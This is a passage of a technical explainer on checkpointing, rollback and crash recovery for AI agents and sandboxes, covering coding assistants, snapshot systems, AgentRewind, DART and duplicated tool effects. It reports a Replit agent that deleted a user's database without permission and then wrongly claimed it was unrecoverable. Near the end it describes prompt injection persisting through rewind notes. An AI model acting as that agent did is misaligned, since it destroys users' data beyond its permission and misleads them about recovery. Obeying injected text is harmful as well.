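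Restoring only the code would also lose the address from disk, but the conversation would still contain the text of `legacy.py`, so the agent could write the file again. Restoring only the conversation would keep the merged settings. The outcome also depends on whether the agent edited `legacy.py` before deleting it, which the developer probably didn't notice. If the agent had made even a small change with its Edit tool, Claude Code would have a backup, and the rewind should bring the file back.

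Cline would handle this case better. It commits the workspace after shell commands as well as edits, so going back to the checkpoint before the edit restores both files.

### Other coding assistants

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, also uses a hidden Git repository, but it saves *before* a change. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists as triggers Hermes's own file tools and a set of destructive shell commands, including `rm`, `mv` and redirecting output into a file. Running a script that deletes files isn't on the list, although the next checkpoint will record whatever the script leaves behind. Hermes also saves the current state before a rollback, so the user can reverse it.

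Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, saves a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that changes files. Each checkpoint includes the conversation and the tool call that was about to run, according to Google's guide. On a restore, Gemini CLI proposes that call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. According to Cursor, checkpoints in its AI code editor track only the agent's changes, and users should not rely on them for manual edits. The current version still creates a checkpoint on every prompt where the agent changes code, according to a reply in the support thread *Cursor 3*.

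| Assistant | When it saves | What it saves | How long it keeps checkpoints |
| - | - | - | - |
| Cline | After each tool use, including commands | All files in the workspace, including those the user's own Git repository doesn't track | No default limit |
| Hermes | Before file tools and listed commands, at most once per folder per turn; off by default | Project files up to 10 MB each | 20 per project and 500 MB in total; deletes a project's history after 7 days without use |
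| Gemini CLI | When the user approves a file-changing tool; off by default | Project files, conversation, pending tool call | On the user's machine |
| Cursor | On each prompt where the agent changes code | The agent's own changes | Until automatic clean-up |

Hidden Git repositories don't save everything either. Docker says its agent, which uses the same method, leaves out new files over 2 MiB and files that the project tells Git to ignore. Projects often tell Git to ignore files with passwords and local settings, which an agent can still delete. Hermes skips folders with more than 50,000 files and doesn't save the contents of one Git repository inside another. It also takes no checkpoints when its commands run in a container. A reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains that Cursor intentionally shows no restore button for agents that run in the cloud, because their changes aren't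 in the user's local workspace.

Rewinding is less predictable when agents share a workspace. Two Claude Code sessions in the same folder each track their own edits, so rewinding one usually leaves the other's work alone. But if both have edited the same file, rewinding one can discard the other's changes to it. Cline's checkpoint covers the whole workspace, so restoring files from it should also revert any file changes another agent has made since.

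Hermes tries to roll back only its own changes. It records a fingerprint of each file its tools write. A rollback skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint, or that Hermes never wrote, and lists the skipped files for the user. The `--all` option overrides this. Read literally, the rule also skips a file that Hermes deleted with `rm` but never edited, so the developer in the example might need `--all` to get `legacy.py` back, and would then lose any manual edits made in the meantime. A lock stops two Hermes processes from using the checkpoint store at the same time, but it doesn't separate their edits. Nous Research recommends giving each parallel agent its own *worktree*, a separate working folder attached to the same Git repository.

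### Saving a whole machine

None of the file methods saves running programs, and separate folders don't isolate those programs from each other. Many agents therefore run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose entire state the operator can save. A sandbox may be a container, which is a closed-off group of processes on a shared operating system, or a virtual machine, which has simulated hardware and its own operating system.

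E2B's sandboxes are small virtual machines that run on Firecracker, software from Amazon Web Services. E2B pauses the machine while it takes a snapshot, which by its own figure takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory. According to the security study by Wu and colleagues, a restore creates a new sandbox from the snapshot, and the running programs carry on from where they were. E2B keeps a snapshot until someone deletes it, and the same snapshot can start any number of sandboxes.

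An older Linux tool, CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), works on processes instead of whole machines. It stops a process and its children, writes their memory and a list of their open files to disk, and later rebuilds them. It reopens the files by name but doesn't save their contents, so a CRIU checkpoint needs a matching copy of the disk. Newer systems often pair it with ZFS, a file system that can take a snapshot in milliseconds because it writes changes to new locations and leaves the old data in place. *Planarian* (2026) and a system called Crab both use this combination.

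In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent needs its processes restored after a crash. For each of three combinations of agent and model, they chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve without interruption, recorded its runs, and replayed them with one crash at a random point. Two of the agents worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded on the final state of the sandbox. Restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 13% of runs for Claude Code and 8% for iFlow-cli. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% and 42%. The third agent repaired bugs from SWE-bench, which is graded only on the final code, and restoring the conversation and files was enough in every run.

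When recorded decisions are replayed, the agent can't notice that a server is missing and restart it. In a separate test on 50 tasks, when only the conversation was restored, recovery succeeded in 6% of replays and 28% of runs with a live model. When the files were restored too, the live model did worse than the replay (34% against 48%), apparently because some of its repairs disturbed the environment further. File checkpoints therefore work well for ordinary code editing but poorly for recovering an agent that runs services.

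### Saving less often: Crab

Saving everything after every step is correct but slow when many sandboxes share a computer. On a 128-core AWS server, a ZFS snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, but CRIU took 47 seconds when 64 sandboxes each saved a gigabyte of memory at once. A typical agent turn in those tests lasted 3.3 seconds.

Crab reduces the number of checkpoints. It runs as a proxy between the agent and the model service. When the agent sends its next request to the model, the tool calls from the previous turn must have finished, so the state is consistent and can be saved. Crab passes the request on immediately, checks what has changed, and saves it while the model is working. If the model's answer arrives before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds the answer until it is.

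Crab monitors the operating system for changes that last beyond the turn, such as a modified file or a program that is still running. It doesn't rely on the command's text, because a command like `python script.py` doesn't show what the script will do. In a test on 2,063 hand-labelled turns, Crab missed no changes but occasionally took an unnecessary file snapshot.

Depending on what changed, Crab saves files, processes, both or neither. Each checkpoint is then a pair

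$$C_i = (P_j, F_k)$$

where $P_j$ is the latest saved process state and $F_k$ the latest saved file state. Suppose turn 0 changes both, turn 1 only files, turn 2 nothing, turn 3 only processes, and turn 4 only files. The checkpoints are $(P_0, F_0)$, $(P_0, F_1)$, $(P_3, F_1)$ and $(P_3, F_4)$. The two halves of $(P_3, F_1)$ come from different turns, but they belong together because no file changed between turn 1 and turn 3. This is what separates Crab's mixed pairs from the harmful mixture in the `legacy.py` example.

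If the agent program runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes on every turn, so Crab ignores those changes when deciding whether to save processes. After a restore, the agent's memory may therefore be older than its files, and it might repeat an action such as adding a line to a file. Crab prevents this by recording every model response. When the restored agent repeats an old request, Crab answers from the record in a way that skips the old actions, until the agent has caught up with its files.

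When an agent runs outside the sandbox, a crash can interrupt a command it is waiting for. Crab sends the command again after the restore. That is fine for changes inside the sandbox, which the restore has undone, but if the command had already sent a request to a bank, the bank would receive it twice.

Crab's selective approach took no checkpoint on 87% of Claude Code's turns, 75% of those by SWE-agent (the bug-fixing agent), and 70% of iFlow-cli's. With 96 sandboxes on the server, a full checkpoint after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long as undisturbed runs. With Crab, task times stayed within 1.9% of undisturbed runs, even with a crash and a recovery in each run. With only 16 sandboxes, full checkpoints caused no measurable delay for Claude Code, so Crab mainly helps operators who run many sandboxes on each machine. One such operator, the sandbox provider Daytona,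 reports that it is adapting the method in its research projects.

### Saving faster: DeltaBox

Some agents go back so often that even a one-second restore is too slow. In a *tree search*, for example, an agent tries a step, scores the result, and may then return to any earlier point to try another. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a step in such a search changed, on average, about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore tries to avoid copying the unchanged data.

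DeltaBox keeps files in layers, with the agent's changes going into the top layer and everything below it read-only. To save a checkpoint, it makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty one above it. To restore, it switches back to the chosen checkpoint's layers and adds an empty one on top. Linux has long had a layered file system, but changing its layers normally means disconnecting it, which isn't possible while the agent has files open. DeltaBox's modified version makes the switch in 0.19 milliseconds with the files still open.

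For processes, DeltaBox uses `fork()`, a standard Linux call that duplicates a running process. (An agent framework's fork is a different operation, though `fork()` is a fast way to create one.) Duplication is quick because the two processes share memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template and, on a restore, duplicates the template. Because `fork()` can't safely duplicate live network connections, a separate process holds the connection to the model. DeltaBox also writes a CRIU copy to disk in the background. It restores from that copy if it has discarded the template to save memory or if the agent had several threads or child processes running.

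The tests replayed recorded searches for bug fixes in SWE-bench, each with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores, on a 96-core server. The average times were:

| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
| - | - | - |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms (9.3 ms from the CRIU copy) |
| E2B, on the same server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another virtual-machine sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
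| Copying files and rerunning earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so saving them doesn't noticeably delay the agent. Over whole searches, saving and restoring added 1 to 2% to the time spent on the model and tools, compared with 64 to 86% for E2B.

DeltaBox is this fast partly because it restores less. E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores one agent's processes and files inside a machine that keeps running. Dong and colleagues say it doesn't restore the operating system's kernel or any files outside the managed task folder, so if the agent changed a system setting elsewhere on the disk, that change would remain. The figures also can't be compared directly with Crab's, which come from tests of crash recovery, instead of search, on a different server. The two methods could work together,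 since Crab takes fewer checkpoints and DeltaBox reduces the overhead of each one.

### Branches that compete

A fast restore also makes it practical to start several branches from one point. Wu, Chang and colleagues tested this for training, where a model learns from many attempts that share a beginning. Starting the extra attempts from a saved sandbox instead of repeating the shared part used 40 to 64% fewer tokens. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) offers branching as a service that an agent framework can connect to once and then use with a choice of checkpoint systems.

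*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes building the rules for which branch survives into the operating system. The mechanism is a *branch context*, a private view of the files together with a group of processes. Suppose an agent has three ideas for fixing a bug. The system freezes the original folder and starts three branches. Each sees the original files and its own changes but can't see the other branches. When one passes the tests, it *commits*, and the system copies its changes into the original folder. The other two are now out of date, so the system rejects any later attempt by them to commit. A branch that fails can *abort*, which discards its changes and leaves the others running. Branches can also have their own branches, each of which commits to its parent.

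Letting the first commit win means the system never has to merge two sets of edits to one file, but the fastest fix may not be the best one. A library that comes with the system can instead let all branches finish and commit the one with the highest score.

Wang and Zheng have so far built only the file half, a file system called BranchFS that needs no administrator rights. On a computer with a six-core laptop processor, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. The process half is a proposed addition to Linux, `branch()`, which would copy memory and reliably stop the losing branches' programs. They hadn't implemented it when they published the paper in February 2026.

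Aborting a branch doesn't undo what it did over the network. If all three branches email a customer that the bug is fixed and only one commits, the customer still gets three emails, two of them about discarded fixes. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such actions back until a branch commits, but leave this to future work.

### Several machines from one snapshot

Machines started from the same snapshot begin with identical memory. In a blog post, AWS engineer Brooker (2022) explains that this is a problem for programs that rely on unique or random values, such as labels for database entries and requests. Most random numbers on a computer come from a generator that calculates each number from an internal state. If two machines start with the same state, they produce the same numbers until their generators receive different input.

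Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that this happens in widely used software. In their tests, a restored copy of Firefox used the same secret for its encrypted connections to two different websites, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. Each site therefore had the secret that protected the user's connection to the other. A restored web server could use the same random value for two digital signatures, which would reveal its private signing key. The applications had stored random values in memory before the snapshot and used them after each restore. Requesting new values from the operating system does not always help, because restoring a snapshot resets the system's generator too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found that, in some cases, Linux's generator produced the same bits every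 time it resumed from a given snapshot.

Linux now has a partial fix. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever a virtual machine starts from a copy or returns to an earlier state. When the Linux kernel detects the change, it gives its random number generator a new starting point. Slides from FOSDEM's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) describe the mechanism as "slightly racy" because the kernel must first handle a notification, and a program may ask for a random number before that happens. The mechanism also covers only the kernel's generator. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, noted that all other generators and existing identifiers stay the same after a machine is cloned, and Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns similarly about applications that keep their own store of randomness.

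The rest is up to developers. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells them to create identifiers, secrets and random values after a machine starts, not before the snapshot, and to use a hook that runs at start-up to replace any that already exist. It also recommends using cryptographic libraries that draw on the operating system's random number generator, installing a patched version of OpenSSL, and checking whether old network connections still work.

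Restoring a process inside a running machine, as DeltaBox does, would not trigger the VMGenID signal, because the machine hasn't been restored. The kernel's random number generator keeps running, so programs that use it get new numbers. A program that keeps a generator in its own memory could produce the same numbers in every branch unless it reseeds the generator when a branch starts.

Giving each restored machine new randomness doesn't change the passwords and access tokens already in its memory. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) treats these secrets as a separate problem from uniqueness. If an agent logs in to a service before the snapshot is taken, every machine started from that snapshot has the same login session. The service may be unable to tell the machines apart, and cancelling the session to cut off one machine cuts off all of them. It is safer to take the snapshot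 first and have each machine log in separately. If a snapshot may contain secrets and can't be deleted, the documentation for the sandbox tool Crabbox advises replacing those secrets.

Duplicate identifiers can also cause the protection against duplicate payments to block a legitimate payment. Suppose two sandboxes start from one snapshot and each pays a different $500 invoice. If the payment program takes its idempotency keys from a generator in the copied memory, both requests may have the same key, and the bank may treat the second as a repeat and not pay it. The ACRFence example had the opposite error, with two keys for one payment. Using the invoice number as the key prevents both errors.

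## When the agent itself decides to rewind

In most of the systems described so far, a person or a controlling program chooses when to restore and which checkpoint to use. An agent that works unattended for hours may be the first to discover that its plan has failed, so there is a case for letting it choose. But restoring the conversation removes the agent's record of the failure and of why it went back.

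### How AgentRewind works

AgentRewind, which Zhuang and colleagues published in August 2026, handles this by making the agent write a note before it rewinds. In outline:

```
notes = []
repeat:
    save a checkpoint: (context, workspace)
    ask the model for its next action
    if the action is an ordinary tool call:
        run it and add the result to the context
    if the action is "rewind to checkpoint k, with note m":
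        add m to notes
        workspace = the workspace saved at k
        context   = the context saved at k, plus all notes
until the task is solved or the run ends
```

The model gets two extra tools for rewinding. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what the model wrote, which tools it called and which files changed before its next decision. The other rewinds to the checkpoint the model chooses and requires a note, which might record a theory that turned out to be false or an alternative worth trying. Notes accumulate, so after a third rewind the model reads all three.

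AgentRewind restores the workspace from a hidden Git repository, much as some coding assistants do. To restore the context, it ends the running program and starts a new one. The new program reads the earlier results from the log and makes its first live model call at the chosen checkpoint.

If the agent reran the earlier steps instead of reading the log, it might reach a different state from the checkpoint it had chosen, and it could repeat an outside effect, such as sending an email. Reading the log avoids both problems, but only for steps before the checkpoint.

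AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, and not everything in it. It leaves files that contain secrets as they are, deletes caches, and doesn't restore the history of a Git repository at the top level of the workspace. After a rewind, that repository still holds the commits from the abandoned attempt, although the files beside it are back in their earlier state.

### A benchmark for long tasks

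Agent benchmarks seldom test recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. In two benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, agents change the state of simulated services. The survey notes that these benchmarks check whether an action was correct but not whether an agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark, MettleBench, from 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 checks. When the agent submits its work, a program runs the checks in order and describes the first failure in plain language. The agent can then keep working and submit again. It solves the task only if every check passes on the same final state, and the run ends if the same check is the first to fail five times in a row.

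The checks depend on one another. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover colleagues' work that is no longer on any branch. Removing the passwords permanently destroys that work unless the agent has already put it back on a branch. A language model wrote the tasks and their checks. Zhuang and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference solution could pass every check without rewinding, so rewinding can help on MettleBench, but no task requires it.

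Without a way to rewind, seven models solved between 28.0% (Kimi K2.5) and 73.2% (Qwen3.7-Max) of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2%. Zhuang and colleagues then compared four strategies on GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini:

- *Continue*: the agent reads the feedback and carries on from where it is.
- *Restart with notes*: the workspace and the conversation go back to the very beginning, and the agent receives a record of which checks failed in earlier attempts.
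- *Safety review*: the agent continues as normal, but a second model examines each tool call and blocks any that it judges unsafe.
- *AgentRewind*: the agent can continue or go back to a checkpoint of its choice.

The table gives averages over three runs. "Progress" is the share of a task's checks that passed before the first failure.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4, solved | GPT-5.4, progress | GPT-5.4 mini, solved | GPT-5.4 mini, progress |
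| - | - | - | - | - |
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

One task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads FITS files, an image format used in astronomy, and then catalogue a folder of images without altering six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid images. Under Continue, the agent made new broken files that didn't match the originals, and it passed 9 of 10 checks. Restarting restored the files but discarded the finished repairs each time, and after 26 restarts the agent had passed only 8 checks. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, noted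 that the setting destroys files, and passed all 10 checks.

With GPT-5.4, starting over with notes produced about three fifths of AgentRewind's improvement. Choosing a checkpoint added the rest, about 10 percentage points. With GPT-5.4 mini it added 8 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that Zhuang and colleagues didn't build. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of its 89 tasks, Continue solved 78.7% (four fewer tasks), and restarting solved 70.8%.

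The poor result for safety review is only weak evidence against reviewing actions in general, because the reviewer was a small model (4 billion parameters) and the system blocked an action whenever the reviewer failed or gave an unreadable reply.

It is hard to tell how many tokens or how much money the gains required, because Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, time or tokens and report no totals for tokens or money. AgentRewind kept improving after the other strategies had levelled off, so part of its lead comes from making good use of longer runs. It helped little on tasks that were short under Continue and much more on medium and long ones. Connecting it to a new agent program took 150 to 300 lines of code.

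The agent also had help deciding when to rewind. It received a message from an outside program saying that its work had failed and suggesting that it consider going back. Many real tasks have no such checker, and Zhuang and colleagues leave it to future work to develop agents that can judge their own progress.

### What the agent should remember

Zhuang and colleagues also switched off one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

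| Version | Tasks solved |
| - | - |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| Continue, for comparison | 62.2% |
| No notes | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than an agent that never rewinds. One left out the notes, so the agent returned to the checkpoint not knowing about the failure and may well have repeated it. The other rewound only the conversation, which then no longer matched the files, as in the `legacy.py` example. The harm from this mismatch outweighed the benefit of rewinding.

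*Planarian*, by contrast, restores files and processes but keeps the whole conversation, then adds a message describing the restored state and what happened after earlier visits to it. In a test on three video games, the agent could go back to a saved state after losing. Within 100 steps, it reached 15 times the score of an agent without checkpoints in a Mario game, and 1.4 times in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain may be an artefact of saving, which can change the timing of the game's frames. An agent that couldn't rewind but whose game was saved at every step also beat the one without checkpoints.

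AgentRewind did much better when it removed the failed attempt from the conversation, which suggests that a long record of failed work can distract an agent even when a note explains it. But AgentRewind was tested on engineering tasks and Planarian on short games, and neither was tested with the other's approach on the same tasks. A system can also remove an attempt from the conversation without deleting it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that modify themselves, a rewind adds a marker to a permanent log, so a person can still read what the agent no longer sees.

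A note can also be wrong, or become wrong because of the rewind. Take three things that an agent might write down:

- "This setting overwrites the source files." This is about how a tool behaves, and it stays true.
- "The tests pass now." This is about the workspace, and it may be false once the rewind has removed the work that made them pass.
- "The supplier has been paid." This is about the outside world. It stays true, and the restored agent may have no other evidence of it.

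*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes a method that rolls back information belonging to the abandoned attempt when the checkpoint is restored, and keeps only knowledge that the agent can reuse. The paper points out that AgentRewind doesn't explicitly model whether the information it keeps is still valid after a restore.

Even an accurate note is a poor safeguard for payments, because the agent has to remember to write it. That is a good reason to keep such facts in a record the agent doesn't control, as Zheng, Song and colleagues recommended in the laptop example.

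A more serious problem arises with *prompt injection*, where someone writes text to manipulate an agent that reads it. Suppose a web page contains a false claim and the agent repeats it in its note. The rewind removes the page from the conversation but keeps the claim. AgentRewind puts its notes in a system message, where models normally receive the developer's instructions, so the claim could carry more weight after the rewind than before it. The agent would also no longer have the page to check the claim against. MettleBench doesn't measure this risk.

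Such a note would be safer if it recorded where each claim came from and had no more authority than an ordinary tool result. Something other than the agent could also write it. In the restart strategy on MettleBench, a program assembled the notes from the checker's output, which kept out the agent's mistaken theories but also what it had learned. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) gives a web agent a reviewer's reason for the rollback and an instruction not to repeat a failed pattern.

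### When later work depends on the step being undone

AgentRewind lets the agent go back to any earlier model decision, whatever has happened since. For example, a scheduling agent might look up when three people are free, pick a time and send invitations, then discover that the list of free times came from an out-of-date copy of a calendar. A framework can easily restore the look-up step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the time in them may not be on the new list.

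Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, use this example to distinguish a restore that is technically possible from one that leaves the task in a valid state. In their system, a developer divides the task into subtasks and specifies what each one reads and produces, when it counts as complete, and which effects a rollback may cross. When a subtask fails, DART searches that subtask's own checkpoints and restores the most recent one that meets two conditions:

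- Restoring it doesn't undo output that a later, completed subtask has already used.
- Restoring it doesn't cross an effect that the developer has ruled out, such as a submission that nobody can withdraw.

If no checkpoint qualifies, or if DART can't identify which subtask failed, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back locally. Yang and colleagues regard a full rerun as safe but wasteful. Calling it safe seems too generous, since in the calendar example a rerun would leave the first invitations in people's inboxes and could send a second set.

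Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. When a recovery had to preserve work the agent had already committed, rolling back to the start of the failed subtask never worked. DART succeeded every time by choosing a later checkpoint, and it typically repeated one or two actions, compared with 16 to 29 for a full rerun. A version built on LangGraph's checkpoints did as well in three of four settings but failed completely in the fourth, a scheduling task with committed work. The researchers also audited 47 recoveries, of which DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. They found no unsafe rollbacks among the 35, but with so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

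DART requires people to define the subtasks and effects in advance, and it responds only to failures that produce a visible error. AgentRewind is useful for open-ended coding agents, which have no such definitions. A system could combine the two by having the agent propose a checkpoint and a program check it against a list of outside effects. For the invoice agent, a rule like DART's would block a return to the point just after approval, provided the developer had marked the payment as irreversible.

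### An agent that rewinds other agents

A second agent can also decide when to rewind. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each model call, tool call and change to the environment in a history like Git's. A supervising agent can read this history as it grows, start a branch from any point, or discard a branch. The system records a worker's request to act separately from the result, so the supervisor can see a risky tool call and stop it before it runs.

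Shepherd also sorts actions by whether it can reverse them. It undoes changes to files itself. For a database change, it runs a reversing action supplied by the developer. A sent email can't be reversed, so Shepherd can only record it.

Yu and colleagues tested the supervisor on CooperBench, where two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. A single agent that added both features in turn succeeded on 57.2% of 479 feature pairs and took 28.4 minutes on average. Two agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages took 19.8 minutes but succeeded on only 28.8%. When a stronger model supervised them, the two agents succeeded on 54.7% and took 24.2 minutes, nearly matching the single agent's success rate in less time.

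This is evidence mainly for supervision and only partly for rewinding. The supervisor could send a worker advice, restart one worker from a copy of the other's state, or discard a stuck worker, and it preferred to send advice.

A second experiment relied more directly on rewinding. After a workflow failed, an agent proposed changes to it and tested each one by branching the recorded run at the first step the change would affect. This raised the workflow's score on a small part of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 31.2% to 35.2%. Two existing methods for improving workflows produced no gain, and each took more than twice as long.

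### Going back on a website

A web agent usually can't take a checkpoint, because most of the state is on someone else's server. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the agent saves the address of each page it visits. After every action, the model decides whether to carry on or go back. To go back, it picks an earlier page and the browser opens that address.

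Zhang and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks that use live websites. With Llama 3.3, the share of tasks completed rose from 20.9% to 24.1% on one and from 38.1% to 44.3% on the other. The gains with Qwen2.5 were smaller. Both models are now old. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that opening an earlier address doesn't reverse what the agent did on the site. For example, an agent that has placed an order can return to the product page, but doing so doesn't cancel the order.

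*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) takes more account of such changes. Its agent explores a site as a tree of possible actions and can return to an earlier branch. To do so, it opens a second browser tab, goes to the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats the remaining clicks and form entries there. Before each step, it compares the page with a saved copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab as it was.

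WebOperator treats an action, such as submitting a form, as destructive if it changes lasting data. It makes a first guess from the type of button, then checks after the click whether the browser sent a type of request that normally changes data. After a destructive action, WebOperator marks every earlier state as unreachable and begins a new tree from the current page. It also tries safe actions before destructive ones. Using GPT-4o, it completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

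Unlike AgentRewind, WebOperator gives the agent fewer states to rewind to when the outside world changes. This rules out some useful rewinds, since a submitted form doesn't affect every page on a site, but it keeps the agent from relying on a state that may no longer exist.

Agents that operate a whole desktop have a similar problem. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) notes that resetting the computer is often infeasible, so it studies whether these agents can return to an undamaged state through their own actions and then resume the task. It finds that this ability is critical to their reliability.

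### When the agent is wrong about what it can restore

All of these methods assume that the agent knows which earlier states it can reach. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent used by Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, deleted a database without permission, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the company's checkpoints reversed the deletion and that the agent had made up its answer.

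The agent said it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment", which may have made its other statements seem more credible. But a model has only the information in its training and context, and neither included Replit's stored checkpoints, so the agent could only guess about them unless it looked them up with a tool.

Replit's remedy was to make the agent search the company's documentation, according to IT Brew. This should correct mistaken ideas about what the product can do, but the documentation can't show whether a usable checkpoint exists from before a particular deletion, or whether that checkpoint covers the lost data. To find that out, the agent needs a tool that lists the checkpoints and what each one contains, like those in AgentRewind and Planarian. The user should be able to see the same list without going through the agent.

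The opposite mistake could do more damage. An agent that wrongly believes it can undo a deletion may make one it would otherwise have avoided. In the `legacy.py` example, an agent that counted on a rewind to restore the file would learn that it couldn't only after deleting the file.

If an agent wrongly says that missing files can't be restored, and the user believes it and keeps working, the claim can also become true. Assistants such as Hermes keep a limited number of checkpoints, so new ones could eventually replace the one that held the files.

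## How a restored agent repeats tool calls

An agent can be wrong about what it has already done as well as about what it can undo. Suppose the process running the invoice workflow dies just after the bank moves the money. Because `pay` hasn't returned, the resumed run starts from the checkpoint just after approval:

| Moment | Latest checkpoint | Bank's records |
| - | - | - |
| The manager approves | Approved; next step: pay | No payment |
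| The bank moves the money, and the process dies | Approved; next step: pay | $500 paid |
| The run resumes and calls the bank again | Approved; next step: pay | $1,000 paid |
| `pay` returns | Paid; next step: file the receipt | $1,000 paid |

The checkpoint was accurate when LangGraph saved it, and the resumed run follows the next step it lists. The final state shows only one payment identifier and one receipt, so it gives no reason to look for a second payment.

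Wu and colleagues produced this failure in LangGraph with a node that submitted a payment, then fetched a receipt from a different service. When the receipt service returned an error, the node failed, although the payment had gone through. The resumed run started the node from the top and paid again under the same approval. Splitting the node in two would have prevented this case, because LangGraph would have saved a checkpoint between the payment and the receipt. But the process could still crash between the bank's transfer and that checkpoint.

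### Effects that nobody can track

The bank gave the first payment an identifier, say P-881, which the agent held only in the memory of the process that died. The agent's state and the receipt contain only the second payment's identifier, P-882. Anyone who wants the extra $500 back has to find P-881 in the bank's records. Wu and colleagues call this an *orphaned effect*, meaning an effect that persists after the agent has lost the information needed to confirm or reverse it.

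In one example, an agent replaces a cloud credential. It requests a new credential from the cloud service, intending to record its identifier and then revoke the old credential. The service creates the new credential, but the agent fails before recording the identifier. After the restore, the agent repeats the request, gets a second new credential and manages that one from then on. The first new credential stays active, and nobody knows to revoke it. A duplicate payment at least appears in the company's accounts, but an unused credential may go unnoticed until someone audits the cloud account.

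An effect can also become an orphan without the agent repeating a call. Suppose an agent rents a server, goes back to an earlier checkpoint, and this time decides it doesn't need one. The server keeps running and the company keeps paying for it. Protection against duplicate requests doesn't help, because the agent never sends a second request. After a rewind in LangGraph, a person could still find the server's identifier in the original branch's checkpoints, but after a crash like the one above, there may be no record of it on the agent's side.

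Wu and colleagues restored 1,735 agent runs from a randomly chosen checkpoint. In 40 of them (2.3%), an outside effect remained, but the restored agent had no record of it. They checked manually and found that the detection method had missed about a tenth of such cases. Most of the tasks involved terminals, local databases or a simulated household, where few actions reach an outside service, so the rate is probably much higher for agents that handle payments or email.

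### Saving the record first

To avoid paying twice, a developer might have the agent mark the invoice as paid and save the checkpoint before it contacts the bank. If the agent crashes after saving but before contacting the bank, the restored state records a payment that never happened. The agent then goes on to the receipt, and the supplier never gets the money.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows, each with one lasting outside effect. They interrupted every workflow between the effect and the checkpoint, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. They counted a resumed run as a failure if it repeated an effect that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't.

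| Outside effect | Workflows | Failures with the effect first | Failures with the record first |
| - | - | - | - |
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These figures indicate that a resumed agent hardly ever notices the error and corrects it without help. They don't measure how often crashes cause such errors in practice, because the interruption always came at the worst possible moment.

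The order still determines which error occurs, so a developer can choose the less harmful one. Customers would rather miss a marketing email than get it twice, but a repeated safety alert is better than a missing one. For a payment, both errors are bad enough that the developer needs a way to check whether the payment went through.

### Frameworks that repeat recorded work

A framework can't save the result of an effect before receiving that result, but it should be able to avoid repeating work whose result it has already stored. Some frameworks still repeat such work.

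The broadest evidence comes from user reports. Zheng, Yang and colleagues collected at least 45 of them for the ACRFence paper of March 2026, covering problems with the effects of tool calls in 12 agent frameworks. The counts range from one for OpenHands to eight or more for LangGraph. They concluded that none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. In one case, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that work runs again on resume and said the architecture makes this hard to fix.

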